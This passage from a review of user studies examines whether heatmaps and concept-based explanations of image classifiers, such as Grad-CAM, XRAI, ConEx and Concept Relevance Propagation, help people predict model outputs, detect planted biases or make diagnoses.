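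This is weak evidence that one heatmap is as good as another. If a task doesn't require people to locate something, the quality of the heatmap can't affect their performance much. In an experiment on visual quality control, people did have to locate something, and they did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. Similarly, if people did equally well with pixel-level and region-level explanations on a task like guessing ages, we would learn little about which kind is easier to understand.

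### Tasks about the model and tasks about the picture

A little over half of the studies in Müller's review gave people a task about the model, such as predicting its output or finding a fault in it. Most of the others gave people a task about the picture. Heatmaps were much more useful for tasks about the model.

These explanations most consistently helped people find biases, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and snow. Adebayo and colleagues found that people who saw heatmaps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. The maps helped when the model relied on an accidental clue, but not when its training labels were wrong or the researchers had reset its weights. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its answers.

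In three experiments by Colin and colleagues, participants had to predict a classifier's output. Heatmaps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two similar species of fox. Müller attributes the failure to the heatmaps looking almost the same for right and wrong answers. If the classifier looks at the fox's face in both cases, a map that highlights the face can't show why one answer was wrong.

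In tasks about the picture, heatmaps did not reliably help people recognise everyday objects, tell similar birds apart or diagnose diseases. People who worked with a model and its heatmaps usually did no better than the model alone. The main exception was teaching, where people who received heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test.

The two kinds of task also differ in when heatmaps help:

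| Task | When the model is right | When the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | Usually no help, sometimes harm | Most of the benefit |
| About the picture | Most of the benefit | Usually no help, sometimes harm |

Both rows have exceptions, but the pattern makes sense. People checking a model can treat a strange heatmap as a warning, while people relying on the model to classify a picture may accept a wrong answer because the heatmap looks plausible. In a medical study by Sayres and colleagues, heatmaps improved diagnoses when a disease was present, but led doctors to find disease in some healthy patients. A heatmap that misleads a doctor in this way could still be useful to the engineer who maintains the model.

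How much people like an explanation does not predict either kind of performance. Müller cites a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which heatmaps increased people's trust in a model without improving the decisions they made with it. In an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed, easily interpreted heatmaps made people more likely to agree with the model, whether or not it was right.

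Some of the benefit may also come from seeing an explanation of any kind. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included a "placebo explanation" in a large experiment, which helped to separate this effect from that of the explanation's content. They found that feature attributions were only marginally useful for people's decisions and in some cases made the decisions worse. In some experiments covered by Müller's review, people with heatmaps did better than the model alone, but so did people with deliberately uninformative heatmaps.

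### Predicting a classifier from twelve examples

An early experiment shows that heatmaps can help only a little, even when the task is to predict the model's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants first saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they had to make a prediction about, so they had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

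Participants with heatmaps got 60.7 per cent of the predictions right, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The gap amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14 and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The heatmaps made no difference to how confident people felt.

Both figures are below the 71 per cent that someone would have scored by answering "yes" every time. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. The examples also favoured answering "yes", since the network had reported the animal in nine of the 12. Participants instead seem to have assumed that the network's answer would match what they saw in the photograph. They predicted its answer correctly 79 per cent of the time when it was right, but only 47 per cent of the time when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 37 per cent when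 it missed one that was.

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 84 per cent of the features they named were things a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline. Without heatmaps, the figure was 55 per cent, and people more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this focus on what a map can highlight may have been a disadvantage. Contrast and lighting can affect a network's output, but neither heatmaps nor explanations based on larger units can link them to particular parts of an image. Nor can either highlight something that is missing, so the heatmaps for animals the network overlooked showed very little.

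The researchers also considered LIME but dropped it, partly because most people in their pilot studies preferred layer-wise relevance propagation, which traced the outlines of objects instead of highlighting patches. The experiment therefore didn't test whether superpixels would have helped people predict the network's output better. The pilot preference conflicts with the ratings in earlier sections, where people liked large segments. People may care less about the size of the highlighted regions than about whether they can see the object's shape.

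In an experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed people Grad-CAM maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and asked whether each map fitted an object in the picture. The type of display affected the answers. People were also more willing to accept maps that covered too much than maps that covered too little. That would favour explanations made from whole objects, even when the classifier uses only part of one, such as a dog's face. However, Zhao and colleagues asked only about fit, not about what the model would do.

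### Recognising a scene from a twentieth of the picture

To isolate the effect of unit size, an experiment would have to change only whether scores are assigned to pixels or to regions, and keep the model, scoring formula, colours and amount of highlighting the same. The closest experiments all changed something else as well.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested how well people could recognise a photograph from the parts that an explanation highlights. They used 60 photographs: 20 of lighthouses and windmills, 20 of offices and dining rooms, and 20 of deserts and wheat fields. They made four versions of each, blacking out all but the most important 5 per cent of the picture. In two versions, the visible parts came from Grad-CAM and XRAI explanations of a ResNet-152. In the other two, they came from an earlier experiment in which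 25 people indicated the relevant areas, either by looking at them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze or by drawing around them.

In each trial, participants read a word such as "desert" for one second, then saw the visible parts and pressed a key to say whether they matched. In the first experiment, a wrong word could come from any other category, so people could often rule it out from the colours alone. In the second, with 24 new participants, the wrong word always came from the most similar category, such as "wheat field" for a desert. These are the error rates from the second experiment:

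| Photographs | Where people looked | What people drew around | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouses and windmills | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Offices and dining rooms | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Deserts and wheat fields | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

XRAI did better than Grad-CAM for single objects but worse for rooms. Response times followed the same pattern. For rooms, people took 1.29 seconds with XRAI's selections and 0.98 seconds with Grad-CAM's. The difference in errors for landscapes was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in this one.

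The pictures suggest why. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the more distinctive top. XRAI tended to choose areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair, a window or a computer screen, but a screen on a black background is just a dark rectangle. For a dining table, Grad-CAM more often showed the dishes along with some of their surroundings. Critics of pixel scores object that a pixel means nothing apart from its neighbours, and the same was true here of some whole regions with clean borders.

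XRAI and Grad-CAM both highlight connected areas, so the experiment doesn't compare pixels with regions. It also changes several things at once, because the two methods differ in their formulas, their borders and the places they highlight, and only the total visible area was the same. People who use heatmaps normally see the rest of the picture too, so they would have no trouble recognizing a dark screen on a desk. Müller and colleagues describe their work as basic research for this reason.

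They also report an earlier experiment by Lu and colleagues that comes closer to the question. It compared four attribution methods in a similar task, and people classified pictures more accurately from a method that highlighted connected areas than from methods that highlighted scattered pixels. This is evidence that people recognise connected areas more easily when they can see nothing else. But the methods also differed in other ways, so they may have highlighted different parts of the picture.

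In Müller and colleagues' study, participants' preferences matched their performance. Thirty-two of them later rated how well each set of visible parts depicted its category, on a scale from 1 to 10. XRAI scored 8.6 for objects and 4.5 for rooms, while Grad-CAM scored 6.7 and 7.2. The match between preference and performance is not very surprising, because the rating question was close to the task. People can probably judge whether they recognise a dining room more easily than whether they understand a neural network.

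With 5 per cent of the picture visible, the network couldn't recognise any of the rooms, whichever method had chosen the parts. As the researchers revealed more, XRAI's selections for rooms overtook all the others at about 25 per cent, although people had found them the hardest of all to recognise. The comparison is loose because people never saw the larger areas, but it suggests that the parts a network can use best are not necessarily the ones people recognise most easily.

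### Fine and coarse maps of the spine

In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) measured how well doctors detected fractures in X-rays of vertebrae with the help of a network and its heatmaps. Two specialists chose 18 images that covered easy and difficult cases. The researchers made the heatmaps from two layers near the end of the network. Maps from the earlier layer highlighted small anatomical landmarks, while maps from the later layer highlighted broader areas.

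Diagnoses were more accurate with the finer maps, particularly among experienced doctors. According to Müller's review, the level of detail made a difference only for the more expert readers. An expert can presumably recognise a small landmark and knows what a fracture there looks like, so a broad patch of colour only makes the location less precise. This result is evidence against always preferring large units.

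However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unit size. Different layers of a network respond to different patterns, so the two maps could highlight different places as well as areas of different sizes. The result shows that experts can benefit from more detail than the usual map provides. But both maps are coarser than pixel scores, so it doesn't show that experts would benefit from a score for every pixel.

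The researchers also compared the traditional colours with a scheme whose colours depended on whether the network predicted a fracture. A doctor in an earlier study had suggested this scheme so that readers could see the prediction at a glance. Diagnoses were more accurate with the traditional colours, though Müller's review reports that this effect was limited to the less expert readers. A sensible request from the people who will use a heatmap may therefore not help them.

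### Finding a planted bias

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, let the size of the regions vary within a single explanation. Their method, xAiTrees, merges pixels into small regions and small regions into larger ones, forming a tree that covers the whole picture. It hides each region above a minimum size and records the effect on the model. It then adds the importance of large regions to the smaller ones inside them. In a photograph of a dog and its owner, for example, the dog's eyes gain more importance than the owner's if the dog's face affected the model and the owner's face didn't.

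The researchers tested the method with people by training three networks to distinguish cats from dogs, each on photographs with a planted bias. In the first network's training photographs, cats appeared only on cushions. In the second's, dogs appeared only with grids, and in the third's, cats appeared only with people. For each bias and each method, 34 volunteers looked at explanations of the same five photographs and said what the highlighted areas showed. The table gives the percentage who named the bias. "Tree" means the regions came from the tree and followed visible edges.

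| Method | Cats on cushions | Dogs with grids | Cats with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| LIME | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Ordinary occlusion | 6 | 0 | 32 |
| Tree with occlusion scores | 3 | 39 | 12 |
| Tree with ranking scores | 19 | 47 | 36 |

The last row combines larger, nested regions with a different scoring rule, so its better results can't be credited to the regions alone. When a region is removed, the ranking score measures how far the picture moves in a list of pictures ordered by their scores for that class, not how much its own score changes. The fairest comparison of units is therefore between ordinary occlusion and the tree with occlusion scores. The tree did far better for the grids, much worse for the people and about the same for the cushions, where the difference was one volunteer. Keeping the same kind of tree and changing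 only the scoring rule improved the results for all three biases.

Two other rows of the table make it hard to conclude anything about the size of the highlighted areas. Integrated Gradients scores single pixels, yet more people found each bias with it than with Grad-CAM, which highlights broad areas. In an experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, which Müller's review describes, Grad-CAM instead helped people report that a model relied on an artefact, while people with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance. The ranking of these two methods evidently depends on the bias, the network or the pictures.

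Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also built trees from the network's Integrated Gradients scores instead of visible edges. With ranking scores, none of the volunteers noticed the cushions using these trees, 27 per cent noticed the grids, and 39 per cent noticed the people, slightly more than with the tree in the table. The two kinds of tree used the same formula and differed only in their regions. Regions that followed visible edges were clearly easier to interpret for the cushions and grids, which fits the preference for visible outlines in other experiments.

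Ranking scores helped people more than occlusion scores did, but they did worse on a separate perturbation test of faithfulness. Hiding the top regions in ordinary photographs of cats and dogs changed a ResNet18's prediction in 22 per cent of cases with ranking scores, compared with 35 per cent with occlusion scores.

The main comparison did not include an unbiased network as a control. A method that always highlighted the background would therefore have done well, even though it would make every unbiased model look biased.

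### Combinations of patches

In most of these experiments, each explanation gave every unit a single score. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, instead showed people what happens when particular combinations of patches are visible. They divided each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that keep the classifier's confidence at no less than 90 per cent of its original value. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80 per cent of the photographs in a large test collection. Some photographs had several different sets that were each enough on their own.

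Their display, called a Structured Attention Graph, starts with up to three such sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each set is followed by copies with one patch removed, then two, and so on, along with the classifier's new confidence. Shapley values can be the same whether a model needs both of two patches or just either one. The graph shows two separate sets of one patch each if either is enough, but a single set of two if the model needs both, in which case removing either patch lowers the confidence.

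Sixty engineering students, split into three groups, took part in the main experiment. For each of ten photographs, they saw two copies with different parts covered and had to say which one the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. Each group saw one kind of explanation of the uncovered photograph.

| Explanation | Average number correct out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured Attention Graph | 8.6 |
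| I-GOS, a heatmap method | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |

Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps barely helped with this task. Students with heatmaps were as confident about their wrong answers as about their right ones. Students with graphs were less confident when they were wrong, though they took longer to answer.

The improvement can hardly come from the size of the units, because the researchers chose the 7-by-7 grid to match the resolution of Grad-CAM. But the graph contained several maps instead of one, gave the classifier's confidence for each, and let students click on one of the two covered copies to highlight the related parts of the graph. Forty more students tried versions without the clicking or without the lower levels of the graph, and did significantly worse with both. Students still did better with the version without clicking than with either heatmap, so the extra information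 about combinations was useful by itself.

However, the test suited the graph very well. The graph lists the classifier's confidence with various patches of a photograph missing, and students answered questions about the same photograph with other patches missing. They could often find a similar combination in the graph and compare the numbers. This is a real form of prediction, and single heatmaps failed to support it. But unlike Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants, the students didn't have to predict the classifier's answer for a different photograph.

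## Highlighted regions with a named concept

A score for a region doesn't show which of the region's properties the network used, as in the earlier example of a smile with white teeth. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlights the black eye and red stripe on the bird's head, but doesn't show whether the network used their colour, their shape or both.

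Some methods therefore pair the region with a concept, meaning a recurring visual feature such as red spots or a yellow beak. The explanation identifies the concept with a name, example pictures or both.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) argue in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that heatmaps sometimes fail because the "what" is missing. They recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied five photographs with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs, and did this three times. Each group of about 30 people saw one kind of explanation for one pair of classes. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw any during the tests. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds.

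| Pair of classes | No explanation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 82.5 | 74.0 | 65.6 |
| Two families of leaf | 75.2 | 82.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 60.0 |

The first classifier relied on the background, so people could identify its rule from a map that highlighted snow or grass. The researchers chose leaves that people couldn't tell apart by shape, and knowing where to look helped with these. For the foxes, none of the six heatmap methods did better than giving no explanation.

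Colin and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the highlighted areas looked more alike in the two kinds of fox than in the other pairs. If a map highlights the ears of both animals, the viewer also needs to know whether pointed or rounded ears counted. The fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others on a standard perturbation test, and they were not unusually complex.

This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across three pairs of classes that also differed in other ways. Half of the classifier's answers about the foxes were wrong. If its mistakes followed no rule that people can put into words, naming a feature wouldn't have helped either. The researchers tested only heatmaps, so they didn't show that adding a concept solves the problem. They also describe another group's experiment with artificial pictures, in which concept-based explanations didn't help people identify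 the features that had biased a model.

### From a word to a map

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, attach a written concept to each region. Their method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o lists visible attributes of each class. For "golden retriever", the list included "floppy ears", "black nose" and "friendly expression".
2. A version of Segment Anything that accepts text searches photographs of the class for each attribute. ConEx keeps the attributes that turn up in at least 15 per cent of the photographs and cover enough of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.
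3. The network processes 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. The difference between the average activations is the concept's direction in the network, an idea that goes back to Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors.
4. For a new photograph, ConEx compares the activations at each place with this direction. The result is a map of the concept's presence, from 0 to 1.
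5. It multiplies the presence map by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation.
6. It blacks out the concept's region, measures how far the probability of the class falls, and weights the concept's map by the relative drop. The final heatmap is the sum of the weighted maps.

In symbols, for concept $k$ and photograph $x$,

$$v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-, \qquad C_k = M_k \sum_h \max(0, v_{k,h})\,S_h, \qquad w_k = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus k})}{p(x)}.$$

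Here $\mu_k^+$ and $\mu_k^-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, $M_k$ is the presence map, and $S_h$ is the relevance of channel $h$. The class probability is $p(x)$ for the complete photograph and $p(x_{\setminus k})$ with the concept's region blacked out. The final heatmap is the sum of $w_k C_k$ over all concepts for the class.

Suppose a network gives "hornbill" a probability of 0.8. At one point on the beak, the presence of "yellow beak" is 0.9 and the relevance term is 0.5, so their product is 0.45. On a yellow leaf, the presence is 0.6 but the relevance is 0, so the product is 0. Blacking out the beak lowers the probability to 0.2, a relative drop of 0.75. Multiplying 0.45 by this drop gives the point on the beak a score of about 0.34.

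### What a score for "yellow beak" measures

The name "yellow beak" refers to a colour and a body part, but blacking out the beak removes its colour and shape together. The network's score would drop by the same amount if it responded only to the curve of the beak. The concept's direction doesn't show whether colour mattered either, because the comparison segments show other concepts, perhaps ears or tails, and not necessarily beaks of other colours. An optional refinement even removes comparison concepts that resemble the target. Testing whether yellow mattered would require recolouring the beak without changing its shape, as Hryniewska and colleagues did with a mole.

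ConEx also chooses its concepts without using the network it explains. GPT-4o writes the list and the segmentation model filters it, and both steps favour features of the object itself. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, a faithful explanation has to highlight the snow, but ConEx would probably have no concept for it. Elisha and colleagues nevertheless count it as a strength that their maps exclude misleading background clues.

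On the usual tests of faithfulness, ConEx did slightly better than the best heatmap method and much better than the older ones. Insertion measures the network's score as the highest-scoring pixels appear first, and deletion measures it as they disappear first. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 |
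| IIA, an earlier heatmap method from the same group | 58.0 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.1 | 11.5 |

ConEx has an advantage here because its weights already come from hiding regions and running the network again. The researchers tried several other fillers for the hidden regions and found the same ranking. They also replaced layer-wise relevance propagation with Grad-CAM, which raised Grad-CAM's insertion score from 54.9 to 58.7. The procedure therefore improves an ordinary heatmap, but this comparison doesn't separate how much the concepts helped from how much the extra runs did.

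ConEx also came first on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose parts can be removed without leaving a hole. It scored 0.64 for correctness, against 0.61 for the runner-up. ConEx was given the five parts that the test removes, such as the beak and the tail, as its concepts. The result therefore supports its ranking of parts but does not show how well it handles colour or shape.

A study with 58 participants then compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, two older methods that discover concepts without naming them. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five sets of example pictures, each showing a different concept from the same class. They had to choose the set that matched the highlighted concept.

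| Method | Correct matches | Concepts that people found recognisable | Agreement between people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 |
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 |

Participants wrote the descriptions themselves, so the third column shows that ConEx's example pictures suggested similar words to different people. This agreement matters when naming a concept. However, participants did not have to predict the network's answers, and no group saw plain heatmaps. Participants also rated how well the sets of concepts fitted their classes, averaging 8.5 out of 10. This rating does not show that the network used the concepts, since a list of true facts about golden retrievers would get a high rating even if the network used none of them.

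### Spotting a black border

Achtibat and colleagues compared concepts with plain heatmaps. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, works like layer-wise relevance propagation but passes back only the relevance that flows through one channel of the network, so each channel gets its own map. The method then finds pictures in which that channel contributed most to a prediction, to show what the channel responds to. In the flicker example, the researchers looked at these pictures and named the channels "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted plumage contributed the most, although the ordinary heatmap had highlighted the head.

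The experiment used two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction. A separate group of 25 people saw each method's explanations.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maps with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
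| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People shown Integrated Gradients maps scored close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so they learned almost nothing from the maps. But they were the most confident group and rated their maps among the clearest. The concept explanations got the lowest ratings for clarity.

A border is an unusual test of whether people can tell what the evidence is, though, because anyone who sees that it lies along the edge of the picture can already identify it. The example pictures may have helped simply by giving people more chances to notice a border. The experiment doesn't show that people could have used them to tell whether the evidence was a stripe's colour or its shape. Participants also knew which fault to look for, which an engineer usually doesn't.

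### Boxes without names

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Colin and colleagues' procedure to compare concept-based methods in a study of 465 people. VisionLogic finds the few internal features that are enough to reproduce a network's answer, then looks, for each one, for a region of the picture that switches the feature off when blurred. Participants saw these regions as boxes, like those from ACE and CRAFT, another method that discovers concepts automatically. Otters and beavers replaced the leaves. The table again gives the average percentage of correct predictions over three rounds.

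| Pair of classes | No explanation | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.5 | 85.3 |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0 | 85.5 | 89.4 | 98.1 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.8 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT for the first two pairs, but significantly better than no explanation only for huskies and wolves. In Colin and colleagues' version of that task, location was enough to reveal the rule, and heatmaps had also helped. VisionLogic did not significantly help with the foxes, but there was less room for improvement in this version, because people without explanations already predicted 86 per cent of the answers, compared with 60 per cent in the earlier experiment.

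The boxes were also fairly loose. For a ResNet-50, the typical successful box, or group of boxes, covered 46 per cent of the picture. The search switched the feature off in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for a search with randomly placed rectangles of similar size. A box that large may well contain the fox's ears, but a viewer can hardly tell from it that the ears are the concept.

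None of these experiments shows that the benefit comes from naming the concept. VisionLogic's participants saw only regions, Achtibat and colleagues' participants saw regions with example pictures, and ConEx's participants supplied the words themselves. Of the three, example pictures have the strongest support, because Achtibat and colleagues' participants did better with them than with any ordinary heatmap. But those participants also saw several maps instead of one, so a fair test would show the same maps with and without the pictures, and with and without a name.

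### French fries and matchsticks

Names save readers from having to work out what a row of pictures has in common, but they can be too specific. Geng and colleagues found a feature that responded to foxes' ears and to the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. In Achtibat and colleagues' study, a channel that detected watermarks on pictures of safes also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, so the name "watermark" would be accurate for only some of the pictures.

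*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to name the concepts. The program gives GPT-4o the example pictures for a channel from Concept Relevance Propagation and prompts it to identify their common pattern. It then prompts GPT-4o to explain how this pattern appears in the photograph and how it relates to the predicted class.

For a photograph of a cheeseburger, one channel's example pictures showed wooden sticks, matchsticks and pipes, and its map highlighted the French fries. GPT-4o explained that the network had recognised the fries, which supported the prediction because they often come with cheeseburgers. That may be right, but the channel may also respond to any row of thin, parallel objects, and the link between fries and burgers came from GPT-4o's general knowledge. The instructions encourage such links by requiring GPT-4o to check whether a concept that isn't visible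 in the picture often occurs together with something that is.

Twenty-one volunteers rated the explanations of eight photographs. In 78 per cent of their answers, they agreed that the description fitted the example pictures. They agreed less often, in 61 per cent of answers, that it identified the highlighted areas in the photograph. Agreement about the highlighted areas was 85 per cent for the most relevant channel in each photograph, but 52 to 58 per cent for the other four channels.

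People still called the explanations useful 65 per cent of the time. The published percentages imply that they did so about a third of the time even when they did not accept that the description fitted both the example pictures and the highlighted area. This suggests that a fluent description can persuade people who doubt the match, but doesn't prove it, because the volunteers only gave ratings and the researchers included no deliberately wrong names. Cabitza and colleagues did include deliberately wrong reasons in their experiment with heart traces, but didn't attach them to highlighted regions.

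### Walking or standing on the tracks

Example pictures can also mislead viewers who don't notice when the pictures don't match. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 people and a simulated AI system that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. For each scene, participants saw a heatmap and five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the system had recognised. They rated how well the system had performed from 0 to 100. The examples in the table are for a scene in which someone walks on the tracks, and the ratings are averages over all scenes.

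| Match | What the snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

People clearly noticed when the relation to the tracks was wrong. But they rated a consistently wrong action as highly as a sensible generalisation, even though only the wrong action means that the system misread the scene. Their labels for the snippets suggest a reason, since only 35 per cent mentioned an action when every snippet showed the wrong one. "Person on tracks" describes both someone walking and someone standing there, so a familiar name at that level of detail would hide the mistake.

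Ratings also depended heavily on whether people agreed with the system's decision. When it classified a scene as dangerous, even irrelevant snippets got an average rating of 44.3 from people who agreed, while precise snippets got only 40.7 from people who disagreed. This is understandable, since people were rating the system's performance as a whole, but a high rating is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the explanation.

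*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) studied example pictures that match the classified scene too well. If all of them have the same background as the scene, the system may be relying on the background. An instruction video warned the 59 participants that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on other pictures. Each feature was either repeated in all five example pictures or varied between them, and participants rated the system on the same scale.

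| Feature | Repeated | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People sensibly preferred the system to be consistent about the three relevant features. They should have preferred variation in the background, but their ratings did not differ significantly. Only five people rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher than consistent ones, while 14 did the opposite. The photographs all came from one railway testing facility, so the backgrounds may have looked too similar for people to notice the repetition.

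Müller and Klausing cite Colin and colleagues' experiment as evidence that concept-based explanations help people detect biases, but participants in that experiment saw only heatmaps. A heatmap of a wolf can highlight the snow directly, whereas people in the railway experiment had to compare six pictures, notice that the background kept appearing, and conclude that this was a fault.
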